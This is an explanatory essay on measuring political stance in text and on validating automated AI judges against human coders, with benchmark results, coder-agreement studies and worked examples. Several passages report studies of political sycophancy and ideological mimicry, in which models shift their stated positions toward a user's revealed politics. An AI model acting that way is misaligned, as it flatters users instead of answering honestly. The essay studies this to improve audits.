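Ignoring the target is sometimes reasonable, because a reply such as "Fake news" denies a rumour whatever the rumour is. Li and Scarton (2023), in *Can We Identify Stance Without Target Arguments?*, had two people read replies to rumours without the original tweet and decide whether they needed the tweet to tell the stance. In the test data, the stance was clear without the tweet for 72% of the denials but only 13% of the supportive replies. The two readers agreed on 72.5% of the replies, with a kappa of 0.57, so these percentages are rough.

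A classifier that saw only the reply scored 0.749 on replies that stand alone and 0.346 on those that depend on the rumour, measured by a variant of F1 that gives extra weight to support and denial. A classifier that also saw the rumour scored 0.329 on the dependent replies, although the added context should have helped.

Li and Scarton then blanked out the rumour, or swapped in a different one, and counted how many labels stayed the same. Among the dependent replies, 70% of the "deny" labels were unchanged when the rumour was blanked out and 83% when it was swapped. "Support" labels changed more often, with 40% and 54% unchanged. The classifier's labels therefore mostly didn't depend on the rumour, even though it was part of the input.

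They also tested a language model built on Meta's LLaMA, without training it on the task. When the rumour was removed, the model's score fell from 0.318 to 0.227 on the dependent replies and from 0.685 to 0.319 on the replies that supposedly stand alone. The missing rumour may simply have confused the model, so the drop on the dependent replies isn't clear evidence that it was using the target.

*Debiasing Stance Detection Models with Counterfactual Reasoning and Adversarial Bias Learning* (Yuan, Zhao and Qin, 2022) gives an example of this failure. One SemEval tweet mocks Hillary Clinton's claim to transparency by mentioning her deleted emails. BERT correctly labelled the tweet "against" Clinton, but it gave the same label when the target was the feminist movement and when it was atheism.

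They tested this at scale on altered versions of SemEval from an earlier paper, *SSR* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). BERT, given the target as well as the tweet, scored 0.69 on the original data, 0.47 when the targets were replaced with other ones, and 0.17 when they were negated. Random guessing scores about 0.3 on the original benchmark. A classifier that ignores the negation would score well below that, because it would swap "for" and "against". None of the ten methods compared, including several designed to resist shortcuts, scored above 0.26 on negated targets.

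### New topics and leaked answers

An evaluator who wants to use a stance classifier on 200 issues needs it to work on topics it wasn't trained on, and the trained classifiers mostly didn't. BERT's score fell from 0.72 on health mergers to 0.43 on the Disney-Fox merger, although the task and labels were the same. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, BERT trained on the five SemEval targets scored 0.28 on tweets about Donald Trump, and their improved method scored 0.41.

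General language models don't need training on each topic, but their scores also vary a lot between topics. In *Stanceformer*, Garg and Caragea (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on the SemEval tweets without giving it any examples. It scored 0.73 on Clinton and 0.25 on atheism. Its average over the four topics they used was 0.56, which is not close to either score. On tweets about Covid-19, it scored from 0.51 for school closures to 0.77 for face masks.

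The low score may partly reflect a difference between the prompt and the codebook. Mohammad and colleagues told their coders to count support for something opposed to the target as a stance against the target, so a tweeted prayer can count as a stance against atheism. A model that hasn't been given this rule could understand the tweet and still sensibly answer "neither". A researcher can fix this by adding the rule to the prompt.

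High scores may also reflect answers a model saw in training. Mohammad and colleagues put the SemEval tweets and their labels on a public website in 2016, and language models learn from huge amounts of web text. Outsiders can rarely inspect the training data to check. GPT-3.5's result on atheism suggests it hadn't memorised all the labels, but having seen some of them could still raise a score. The safest remedy is to label new texts written after the model's training ended. Changing the targets also helps, because a memorised label for the old target is no use for the new one.

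### What language models changed

Studies disagree on whether large language models detect stance better than small trained classifiers, and *Stay Tuned*, a paper on improving stance detection, lists results on both sides. In Garg and Caragea's tests, GPT-3.5 did worse than a trained BERT on SemEval (0.56 against 0.61) and about equally well on tweets about Trump, Biden and Sanders (0.79 each).

Language models seem to make more use of the target. In *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance*, Ng, Cruickshank and Lee (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and seven open models of about the same age on three benchmarks. One prompt asked whether a text was for, against or neutral without naming the target. On SemEval, the models averaged 0.44 with this prompt and 0.57 with one that named the target. GPT-3.5 improved from 0.41 to 0.61. On a set of news articles, though, naming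 the target raised the average only from 0.40 to 0.41.

Misspellings may be less of a problem than they were. Kaushal and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Schiller and others in which misspellings, paraphrases and negation all misled stance classifiers. When Ng and colleagues wrote "Hilary Clintom" and "Donold Trump" in the prompt, average scores did not change. This was a milder test, since it misspelled only the target and not the text. Using only a politician's last name did more harm than the typos, lowering the average from 0.39 to 0.37 with one prompt and from 0.33 to 0.32 with another.

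The most detailed comparison of stronger models is by Niu and Zhang (2026), in *SICI*. They rate how much inference each pair of text and target requires by asking seven questions, such as whether the text names the target, whether it relies on irony, and whether the reader needs background knowledge. Each question gets a score from 0 to 4, and the index combines them:

index = 0.65 × (average score ÷ 4) + 0.35 × (highest score ÷ 4)

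A tweet with a 4 on two questions and a 2 on the other five gets 0.77. The formula includes the second term because one severe obstacle can hide a stance on its own. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated the pairs, with no human ratings for comparison. On a sample of 200 pairs, its ratings and those of two other language models had an alpha of 0.771, which supports only tentative conclusions by the standards of content analysis.

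On SemEval, the larger GPT-4o was much better than GPT-4o-mini overall, but not everywhere:

| Result on SemEval-2016 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Macro F1, all tweets | about 0.61 | 0.737 |
| Share labelled "against", index 0.3 to 0.4 | 81.4% | 51.4% |
| Accuracy, index 0.4 to 0.5 | 42.3% | 70.3% |
| Share labelled "neither", index 0.7 to 0.8 | 54.5% | 84.3% |

The small model labelled nearly all fairly direct tweets as opposed, and the larger model did this far less. On indirect tweets, the larger model defaulted to "neither" even more often. The reported percentages call for some caution because the group sizes in one of Niu and Zhang's breakdowns add up to more tweets than the test set contains.

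"Neither" is often the right label for an indirect text. In VAST, a benchmark with a wide range of topics, people had given that label to 250 of the 288 texts with an index of 0.70 or more. In SemEval it was often wrong, and 68 of 87 hard tweets that people had labelled "against" were classified as "neither". Across both benchmarks, among texts in which people had found a stance, accuracy was 76% for an index below 0.45, 61% from 0.45 to just under 0.70, and 32% for 0.70 or more.

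Niu and Zhang also tried to fix the errors on the 187 hardest SemEval tweets by changing the prompt. They added worked examples, had the model reflect on its answer, added Wikipedia lookups, and staged debates between several copies of a model. Nothing beat the plain prompt, which was right 58.3% of the time. Adding examples lowered accuracy to 47.1%. One kind of debate lowered it to 31.0%, producing 105 "for" labels when only five tweets were in favour. Even the plain prompt's result is weak, since by these counts always answering "neither" would score 51%.

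All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Today's models are far more capable and probably have lower error rates. The direction of the error still matters in audits of AI models, because a judge that defaults to "neither" when a stance is indirect will make the audited model look more neutral than it is.

### Political leanings in the labels

A judge with political leanings might classify one side's texts more accurately than the other's. Language models do lean in different directions by default. According to *Relative Counterfactual Contrastive Learning for Mitigating Pretrained Stance Bias in Stance Detection* (2024), BERT tends towards "against" for the feminist movement, while GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, tends towards "for". *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (2024) reports relatively large biases on abortion, feminism, Trump and Clinton, and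 finds that more biased labels are usually less accurate.

To look for a left–right gap, Ng and colleagues sorted the benchmark texts by political side and compared each model's F1 on the two groups. They counted support for Trump as right-leaning and support for Clinton as left-leaning. The gap was statistically significant in all three benchmarks, but the side with the higher F1 differed between the two sets of tweets. (The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which side scored higher in which set.) The eight models didn't differ significantly from one another, and neither did the four prompts. Telling the model to think about the text's political bias first, as in one of the prompts, didn't close the gap.

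Ng and colleagues conclude that the gap comes mainly from the data, and the way they sorted the texts suggests one reason. In SemEval, every right-leaning text is "against" its target, whether the target is atheism, action on climate change, Clinton, feminism or abortion, and every left-leaning text is "for" its target. A model that is better at one label than the other will therefore seem to read one political side better, even if it has no political leaning. The study establishes that accuracy can differ between the sides, which is a problem for an audit that compares them, but not that a model's own leanings cause the difference. To separate the effect of the label from the effect of political leaning, a benchmark would need as many left-leaning texts against their targets as for them.

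Models also associate stances with features of a text that are unrelated to its argument. Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, found that language models wrongly linked simple writing to support for marijuana, and African American dialect to opposition to Trump.

### From tweets to assistants' answers

Stance is easier to judge in an AI assistant's answer than in a tweet in one respect, because the answer usually restates the question and so rarely leaves out the target. In Niu and Zhang's SemEval results, accuracy was 91% when the tweet named the target outright and 61% when the target was hardest to find. Much of the difficulty with tweets may therefore not apply to assistants' answers.

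The benchmarks include few of the cases that an evaluator of AI models most needs a judge to get right. They contain hardly anything like a 400-word answer that presents both sides, disclaims any opinion and then leans one way. SemEval has almost no truly neutral tweets, and none on which the coders were badly split.

*Only a Little to the Left* (2025), a study of political bias in language models, first labelled the models' answers with an off-the-shelf inference classifier that an earlier study had used. The classifier's labels matched hand-made ones too poorly to be usable, so the researchers trained a new classifier on 1,320 of the answers, with separate labels for "neutral" and "unrelated".

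Assistants' answers probably also contain cues that a judge can use as shortcuts. A stock phrase such as "As an AI, I don't take sides" could work the way "block" did in the merger tweets and lead a judge to choose "neither" no matter what follows. The benchmark studies suggest a fairly easy way to look for such shortcuts by keeping the answers fixed and changing the target in the judge's prompt.

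Take a set of answers about rent caps that includes plenty of clearly one-sided ones, and have the judge label each answer several times:

| Target in the judge's prompt | What a sound judge does |
|---|---|
| "The government should cap rents" | Gives the original label |
| "The government should not cap rents" | Swaps "for" and "against", keeps "neither" |
| "Schools should ban smartphones" | Says "neither" every time |
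| "The government should build more public housing" | Matches new labels from human coders |

The test needs one-sided answers because the correct label for a balanced answer is "neither" even when the target is negated, so a judge that labelled every answer "neither" would pass on balanced answers alone. If 50 answers favour rent caps, 20 oppose them and 30 do neither, a judge that overlooks the "not" labels only 30 of the 100 negated pairs correctly. The public housing target is the hardest and the most like real use, because an answer about rent caps may or may not imply a view on public housing.

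The negated target also gives an estimate of how much a judge favours one label. Suppose the average lean is +0.30 for "should cap rents" and −0.10 for "should not". If the judge favoured neither label, the second figure would be −0.30. If the judge's preference for the label "for" adds the same amount to both figures, that amount is half their sum, or +0.10, and the assistant's lean is +0.20.

A politically biased judge could still pass this consistency test. If it classifies every ambiguous answer as favouring rent caps, it will label those answers "for" under the first target and "against" under the negated one, which is consistent. Detecting the bias requires comparing its labels with those of human coders who have read the same answers.

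## How far human coders agree on contested texts

Human coders can reveal an automated judge's bias only if they agree with each other well enough to serve as a standard. On political texts they often don't, even after training. Some of the disagreement comes from mistakes and poor instructions, which researchers can fix. The rest comes from the texts and the coders' own views, and eliminating it doesn't necessarily make an automated judge better.

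### Trained coders and party manifestos

The Comparative Manifesto Project turns election manifestos into data on what parties stand for. Its coders split a manifesto into "quasi-sentences", each meant to express one political idea, and assign a code to every one. The scheme has 56 main codes, many of which combine a topic with a direction, such as "Economic Growth: Positive". Political scientists use the data widely because it is their only time series of party positions. But nearly every manifesto had only one coder, who labelled it once, so the data can't show whether a second coder would have agreed.

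For an experiment in *Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos*, Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2011) had trained coders label a British and a New Zealand text, then compared the results with the manifesto project's "gold standard" codes. According to Benoit's (2011) lecture slides, *Day 3*, the coders took the test online and received text already divided into units, so they only had to choose the codes. Dividing the text adds further variation. When coders did this themselves, their counts of quasi-sentences in one document had a standard deviation of 19.

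Li and Fang (2026), in *Right Domain, Wrong Code*, report that the coders' median kappa with the official codes was 0.43 for the British text and 0.54 for the New Zealand one. They also recomputed plain agreement from the original labels and found that, on average, the 17 coders of the British text chose the official code for 47% of its 107 units, and the 12 coders of the New Zealand text for 60% of its 72 units. Kappa's correction for chance makes little difference because two people choosing among 56 codes seldom match by luck. Content analysts would normally discard data with agreement this low.

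Two consecutive sentences in Benoit's slides help explain why coders disagree. The official code for "National supports a policy of full employment" (National is the party) is "Economic Goals". The next sentence, which rejects unemployment as a tool of economic management, is officially coded "Labour Groups: Positive". Both oppose unemployment, so a careful coder could easily give them the same code or swap their codes.

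The official codes aren't consistent either. Li and Fang found 590 cases in which a manifesto repeats a unit word for word, and in 161 of them (27%) the copies have different codes. The surrounding text may justify some of these differences. But if one coder handled each manifesto, as was usual when Mikhaylov and colleagues did their study, many of the differences probably arose because the coder was inconsistent.

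These errors do not cancel out in the project's best-known index, which subtracts the percentage of left-wing statements from the percentage of right-wing ones. In one test, the official codes put the document at +25.2, while the median tester's codes put it at +5.96, so a clearly right-leaning text came out near the centre. Mikhaylov and colleagues conclude that misclassification is a systemic problem in the data and that the project should simplify its scheme considerably.

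McDonald and Budge defend the data in *Getting it (approximately) right (and center and left!)*. They point out that the estimates have held up in many kinds of research, and they argue that one of the two existing assessments of random error strongly overstates the data's reliability while the other understates it. They and the data's critics could both be right, because noisy labels can track large differences between parties over decades and still misplace a particular manifesto. An audit of five AI assistants has only five positions to compare, so misplacing even one is a serious problem.

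Simpler schemes do seem to help. In *Crowd-Sourced Text Analysis*, Benoit, Conway and colleagues (2015) paid online workers to read political manifestos. According to *Crowd-coding of political manifestos*, an account of the project in the textbook *Bit by Bit*, the workers decided whether each sentence in eight British manifestos from 2010 concerned immigration and, if so, whether it was in favour, neutral or against. They gave more than 22,000 responses within five hours, for $360. The estimates closely matched an earlier survey of experts, and a repeat two months later closely matched the first round. These comparisons are between totals, so individual workers may still have disagreed about many sentences.

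Coders may not need to work sentence by sentence. LSE EUROPP's *Why automated coding of party positions from manifestos may produce misleading conclusions* (2017) compares several measures of parties' immigration policy with a survey of experts. The older manifesto codes matched the experts less closely than a simple count of how much each party wrote about immigration. Having coders read a whole manifesto and fill in a checklist was no less valid or reliable than sentence-by-sentence coding, and it took fewer resources. This gives some support to labelling an assistant's answer as a whole, as most judges do.

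### Four causes of disagreement

Low agreement doesn't reveal its own cause, and the remedy depends on the cause.

| Cause | Typical sign | Can training or a better codebook remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A coder changes the label on a second look | Mostly |
| Vague codebook | Coders split the same way on every text of one type | Yes |
| Text open to two readings | Careful coders accept both labels if the form lets them | No |
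| Coders' own convictions | Labels vary with the coders' opinions | Partly |

Carelessness is the easiest source of disagreement to deal with. Having coders code some texts twice shows how often they slip, and attention checks screen out people who aren't reading. Adding more coders reduces the effect of the slips that remain.

When a codebook is vague, even careful coders have to guess. The two statements about unemployment are one example, and a stance codebook with no rule for "As an AI, I don't take sides" would be another. Each coder settles on their own rule, so the resulting disagreement is systematic. *Systematic and Random Disagreement and the Reliability of Nominal Data* provides a measure of this disagreement, which can help researchers write better instructions.

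Better instructions can't make an ambiguous text clear. Coders would agree on the made-up rent answer from the first section if they followed a codebook rule to ignore the opening disclaimer. But ordinary readers, who haven't read the codebook, would still disagree about the answer.

Prior beliefs can affect labels even when coders try to be fair. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, gave ten coders 200 statements on immigration from election manifestos. They attached party names to the statements at random and left some without a name. Coders were more likely to label a statement pro-immigration if it was attributed to the Greens. The names of mainstream parties had no effect. Coders seemed to rely on the party name when the statement was ambiguous.

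More surprisingly, seeing the name of a populist radical right party made coders less likely to choose "anti-immigration", although such parties are known for opposing immigration. Coders may have compared the statement with the harsher ones they expected from that party, or the abstract reporting this result may contain an error.

A researcher can remove this effect by deleting the names. An evaluator of AI models can hide which company's assistant wrote an answer and cut any sentence in which the assistant names itself. The same precaution may be worth taking with automated judges. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) tests whether party names also sway language models.

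Hiding names does not remove the coders' own opinions. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 short posts were, and then to answer questions about their own attitudes. Five posts contained swearing, five were in African American English and five expressed prejudice against Black people.

For the prejudiced posts, these attitudes correlated with the ratings of racism as follows:

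| Annotator's attitude | Correlation with racism rating |
|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | +0.53 |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.47 |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 |
| Empathy | +0.29 |

A correlation of −0.57 means that a single attitude scale accounts for about a third of the variation in the annotators' average ratings. Race mattered much less. Black annotators rated the prejudiced posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, white annotators rated them 3.59, and the two groups' racism ratings didn't differ significantly. Conservative annotators tended to rate the posts in African American English as more toxic than liberals did, so they weren't more lenient across the board. A second study with 173 annotators and 571 posts found associations in the same direction for racist beliefs and for beliefs about the harm of hate speech.

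Sap and colleagues studied toxicity rather than stance, and they deliberately asked for personal impressions without defining it. That let coders' convictions influence their ratings more than a good codebook would. A rule such as "ignore whether you find the argument convincing" should help, but coders can't apply it if they don't notice that an argument has convinced them.

### One label or the whole distribution

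Most evaluations combine several human labels into one, by vote or discussion, and treat it as correct. This is reasonable because much disagreement is error, and a label that its own coder would withdraw isn't worth preserving as a separate perspective. Anyone can also easily check a single label against the answer and the codebook.

The weak point is how researchers arrive at a single label. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how sixty language models respond to pressure from users, three people labelled the models' behaviour. Their agreement rose from 0.46 to 0.79 after adjudication, in which one person ruled on disputed labels. By the usual conventions, that takes the labels from unusable to almost reliable. But by the paper's own account, the higher figure mostly measures how consistent that one person's rulings were.

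Adjudication also made the test for machine coders harder. The test leaves out one human at a time and passes a machine if it agrees with the remaining humans better than the omitted human does. After adjudication increased agreement among the humans, no single machine coder passed. A claim that a machine coder is as good as a human can therefore depend on whether the human labels were adjudicated first.

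Grimmer, King and Superti (2015), in *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability*, criticise the common practice of refining coding until agreement reaches some threshold, then settling the remaining disputes arbitrarily and ignoring them. They show that this can severely bias the results. Suppose coders agree that 40 of 100 answers favour a policy and 40 oppose it, but split between "for" and "neither" on the other 20. The average lean is 0 if the researcher settles every dispute as "neither", and +0.20 if the researcher settles them all as "for". The coders' original agreement is the same in both cases, so reporting it wouldn't reveal how much the result depends on how the disputes were settled.

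The alternative to aggregating coders' labels is to keep every label and report how they divide, which preserves what Baden and colleagues call valid disagreement. Sap and colleagues recommend looking beyond aggregated decisions and considering ratings together with the raters' identities and beliefs.

A distribution of coders' labels, however, mixes all four causes of disagreement. The same 60–40 split can come from careful readers or from bored ones with a bad codebook. The distribution also depends on who is hired. Measuring it takes many coders, since with ten, an estimated share of 60% has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

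It makes sense to fix the instructions first, then keep the labels that still differ and record who gave them. Keeping only the majority label would permanently lose the distribution, from which that label can be computed at any time.

### When forced choices pick the wrong judge

Keeping all the labels doesn't help if the form prevented coders from reporting what they thought. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study cases where more than one label for a text is defensible, which they later called rating indeterminacy. The usual forced-choice form requires exactly one label, while their alternative, the response set, lets coders tick every label they consider reasonable.

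Suppose 100 coders read the rent answer. Fifty accept only "neither", 10 accept only "for", and 40 would accept either. If the coders must choose one label and three-quarters of those 40 pick "neither", the result is 80 votes for "neither" and 20 for "for", even though 50 coders consider "for" a reasonable label. The votes would be the same if 80 coders accepted only "neither" and 20 accepted only "for".

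Guerdan and colleagues write the process as a formula:

recorded choices = F × (E × considered readings)

The considered readings are the shares of coders who, after careful thought, would accept each possible set of labels. E contains the chances that a coder slips, and F describes how coders choose when they accept more than one label. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even if nobody slips, the considered readings can be worked out from the recorded choices only if the form has an option for every possible set. A yes-or-no form, for example, needs a "maybe" option for coders who accept both answers.

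This can distort the choice of judge, because a judge may break ties differently from people. Take ten answers about rent caps. Four clearly favour them, and for the other six every coder would accept either "for" or "neither" but most choose "neither" when forced:

| Answers | Labels coders accept | Majority when forced | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 clear | For | For | For | For |
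| 1 clear | For | For | Neither | For |
| 6 ambiguous | For, neither | Neither | Neither | For |

Judge A matches the majority label on nine of ten answers and Judge B on only four, so someone using the usual validation would pick A. But coders would accept all ten of B's labels and reject one of A's, which is wrong about a clear answer.

Judge B is also flawed, because it resolves every ambiguous answer in the same direction. Its labels give an average lean of +1.0, but the coders' readings support any average from +0.4 to +1.0. Judge A's average of +0.3 is outside that range. A study of average lean would do better with a judge that can also return "for or neither", and could then report the range.

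Guerdan and colleagues found a similar reversal with real ratings of online comments. The available data combined "not toxic" and "hard to say", so nobody knows how many of the people who gave that response would also have accepted "toxic". The researchers tried several assumptions about this share. For each one, they measured how often two judge models made the same keep-or-remove decision as the human raters:

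| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 40% | 0.42 | 1.00 |

Sonnet scored higher on agreement with the majority label every time, even under the last two assumptions, where Mistral Small was far better. The swing is extreme, probably because many of the comments had mixed ratings. Both models are old, but the problem comes from the rating form, so newer models don't remove it. The published version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. In it, judges picked by standard validation performed up to 31% worse than those picked with response sets.

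In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, careless errors by human raters mattered less than forced choices. These errors affect the comparison for every judge, so they rarely change which judge ranks best. But they can badly distort estimates of how common a label is, which is what most political evaluations report.

### The ceiling on agreement

Human disagreement limits how well even a perfect judge can score. Suppose that everyone would agree on 70 of 100 answers, and that on each of the other 30 the wider population of coders would split 60–40. The evaluator has three coders label each answer and takes the majority. For an answer with a 60–40 split, the chance that three randomly chosen coders produce the population's majority label is:

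0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

A judge that always gave the population's majority label would therefore match the panel on about 70 + 30 × 0.648, or 89, of the 100 answers. Five coders would raise this only to between 90 and 91. If a judge scores 85%, probably only about four of its 15 disagreements with the panel are avoidable errors. A score of 97% would be suspicious and could mean that somebody adjusted the judge's prompt until it reproduced this panel's labels.

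Majority labels can also make a judge look better than people. On the split answers, an individual coder gives the population's majority label 60% of the time, while the perfect judge always does. The judge scores higher because it never gives the reading that 40% of people prefer. It may predict the majority well without being a better reader than those people. Evaluators should report scores separately for unanimous and split answers, because a miss on a unanimous answer is much stronger evidence that the judge is faulty than a miss on a split one.

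Comparisons between models and human coders of manifestos are easy to misread. Li and Fang tested eight language models on 30,000 quasi-sentences, and the best, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, chose the official code for 48% of them, close to the 47% for trained coders on the British text. But the 30,000 sentences overrepresent rare codes, and the model saw each one without its context, so the two figures don't establish that the model codes as well as a person. The model also wasn't necessarily wrong on the other 52%, because the official codes contain errors. Even ManifestoBERTa, which the project trained on its own coded manifestos, matched only 52% of the official codes on a separate sample.

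### Who should code political answers

A majority vote reflects the opinions of the people who voted. Sap and colleagues screened for political diversity, but the larger group they recruited was still 59% liberal and 29% conservative. If liberals and conservatives read a text differently, the majority label in such a group will usually be the liberal one, so an automated judge that scores highly on such texts will be agreeing with liberals.

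Fixing the number of coders from each side in advance is therefore better. In their second study, Sap and colleagues assigned two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators to every post. For answers about rent caps, a similar panel could have three supporters and three opponents. Opinions on the issue are probably a better basis for selection than demographics, because attitudes predicted the ratings of prejudiced posts much more strongly than race did. A short screening survey on many issues can find these people without revealing which issue they will code. Researchers can ask detailed questions about rent caps after the coding is finished, so that the questions don't influence the labels.

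Coders don't have to be experts if the labels are simple, as the crowd workers who read the British manifestos showed. Specialists are worth paying when an answer is slanted by the evidence it omits, because lay readers won't notice the absence of a study they have never heard of. To learn whether users perceive a slant, users are the right people to ask, but their answers measure something different from the position a codebook defines.

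In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, collecting three ratings per text instead of one improved the choice of judge more than any change in the agreement measure did. But one rating per text on a form with a complete set of options worked as well as three on an incomplete form, so it is worth fixing the form before adding coders.

The evaluator should then compare the judge with each side separately. Sap and colleagues did this for Perspective API, a popular toxicity detector, and found that its scores for anti-Black posts fit the ratings of annotators with more racist beliefs better than other annotators' ratings. A judge labeling answers about rent caps might match 85% of the labels from supporters and 70% of those from opponents. Its overall agreement would be about 78%, which would look acceptable if the evaluator did not also report that the judge reads the answers more as supporters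 do.

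## Automated labels checked against human coders

Researchers who use an automated judge often have people label a small sample of the same texts, then report how well the labels match. These validation samples are the most direct evidence on whether automated judges label stance as people do. But the samples differ in size, who coded them and what the coders could see, so similar agreement scores can reflect very different levels of reliability.

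### Seven validation samples

For *IssueBench*, two authors labelled 500 answers from a pilot study on a five-point scale from "only in favour" to "only against", with a sixth label for refusals. They disagreed on 14 answers (2.8%), which a third author settled. All six labels were fairly common, so chance explains little of the agreement, and the figures imply an alpha of about 0.97. Röttger and colleagues then tested 13 models as judges, with eight prompts each. The best was Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta that was also one of the eight models being evaluated. Its macro F1 was 0.77, or 0.88 if "only" and "mostly" are treated as the same. It almost never confused support with opposition, which is reassuring because the printed prompt mistakenly calls a mostly negative answer a core example of label 2, "mostly in favour".

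*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a model's position moves when the user reveals a political identity, an opinion or both. Three automated judges scored each answer from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right), and the researchers averaged the scores. Three volunteers from the researchers' laboratory, who had not worked on the study, then rated 100 answers from −3 to +3. The researchers made this test deliberately hard by taking all 100 answers from the condition in which the user reveals both an identity and an opinion, where the judges had agreed least.

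Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, studied a related effect they call ideological mimicry, in which a model's stance moves towards the position suggested by a user's wording, assumptions or stated politics. They took the median of three judges' scores on a five-point scale. Three members of the research team rated 200 of the answers, 20 on each of ten topics.

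In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,600 social media posts by politicians in 23 countries. Models wrote a reply to each post and a comment to go with a repost, and a judge decided whether each text supported or opposed the post. For 35 posts, two annotators read the texts alongside the judge's labels and decided whether the labels were correct.

In *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) used 22 models to judge 23,228 arguments that people made on the BBC debate programme *Question Time*. Each model placed every argument on a left–right scale from 0 to 100 or marked it as not political. Crowdworkers did two simpler tasks. Some decided whether single arguments were political, and others chose the more left-wing or more right-wing of two arguments.

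Two other studies used judges for similar tasks. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), the judge scores how strongly an answer endorses a limit on a right. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), it labels what happens to a model's claim after the user disagrees, which is close to counting flips.

| Study | Texts checked | Coders | Scale | Judge and coders | Coders with each other |
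|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues, *IssueBench* | 500 | Two authors, a third for disputes | Five steps plus refusal | Macro F1 0.77 (0.88 ignoring strength) | 97.2% agreement |
| Fu and colleagues | 100 | Three laboratory colleagues | −3 to +3 | r = 0.63 | Not given |
| Macmillan-Scott and colleagues | 200 | Three team members | Five points | r = 0.85; same side 80.5% | r = 0.77; same side 75.9% |
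| Osman and colleagues | 35 replies, 35 comments | Two annotators, a third for disputes | Support, oppose, neutral, uncertain | 31 and 28 labels correct | Not given |
| Robinson and colleagues, single arguments | 800 clearer cases out of 1,000 | Crowdworkers, three per argument | Political or not | Median alpha 0.42 | Alpha 0.32 |
| Robinson and colleagues, pairs | 100 arguments in 934 pairs | 936 crowdworkers | Which is further left or right | Alpha 0.52 to 0.80 for single models | Alpha 0.89 between two pooled rankings |
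| *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* | 100 | Two graduate students | Five points | 80% and 62% exact matches | 56% exact; kappa 0.43 |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* | 320 | One expert, a second for 100 answers | Four outcomes | Kappa 0.52 | Kappa 0.54 |

The abstract of Robinson and colleagues' paper gives an alpha of 0.578 for agreement between people and models on single arguments. In the results section, however, 0.578 is the agreement among the models on whether an argument is political, in the 800 clearer cases. The typical model's agreement with people on those cases was 0.424. People never rated single arguments on the 0-to-100 political scale, so neither figure measures how well the models place arguments on it.

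The pairwise results look much better, because pooling turned quite noisy individual choices into a stable order. Half of the judgments came from people asked to pick the more left-wing argument in each pair, and half from people asked to pick the more right-wing one. The two resulting rankings, each based on about 2,800 choices, agreed with an alpha of 0.889. But three people judged every pair in each version of the task, and all three gave the same answer for only 28% of pairs in the left-wing version and 23% in the right-wing version. If they had guessed evenly among the three options ("equal" was allowed), all three would have matched on 11% of pairs.

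The paper's headline alpha of 0.86 for the best model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, also comes from a favourable subset, the pairs on which both people and models had a clear preference. The model's macro F1 for the individual choices in that subset was 0.48, slightly below the 0.50 of a random baseline, so a good overall ranking doesn't guarantee good individual judgments. A ranking also has no neutral point, so it could put five assistants in the right order from left to right without showing that all five lean left.

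### What correlation leaves out

Real judges can behave much like the two in the earlier example, whose scores correlated perfectly but were never equal. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of planning ability, compares three judges. Two ranked the models almost exactly as the main judge did, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94, but both gave higher scores by a roughly constant amount. That does no harm when the scores are used only to rank models, but in a political audit it would distort every assistant's average position.

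Automated judges that mostly agree with people can still err more often in one direction. In *The Culture Within* (2026), two judges decided whether answers followed a documented cultural norm. Three human annotators, who did not see the judges' labels or know which model had written an answer, made 105 annotations. One judge disagreed with 15 of these and was stricter in 13, while the other disagreed with 14 and was stricter in 12. The annotators found that 59% of the answers followed the norm, compared with about 49% according to the judges.

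Fu and colleagues deal with constant judge bias in a reasonable way, by reporting changes from a baseline. If a judge scores everything two points too far left, the error is the same before and after, so it cancels. They acknowledge that this assumes the bias is stable. The human sample can't be used to test this assumption because it contains no baseline answers. There is also some reason to doubt it, since the judges' scores had rank correlations of at least 0.91 with each other at baseline, but only 0.38 to 0.76 for the shift when the user revealed both identity and opinion. A better check would be to have people rate answers about the same event with and without the user's details.

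A validation sample may also support one result from a study and not another. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues gave models pairs of questions that differed only in contested wording, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", and counted how often the stance reversed. Here are the results for written answers from seven open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download), with each judge scoring alone:

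| Judge | Same side as the human consensus | Share of pairs in which the stance reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 75.5% | 8.4% |
| Command A | 79.9% | 7.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.9% | 20.5% |

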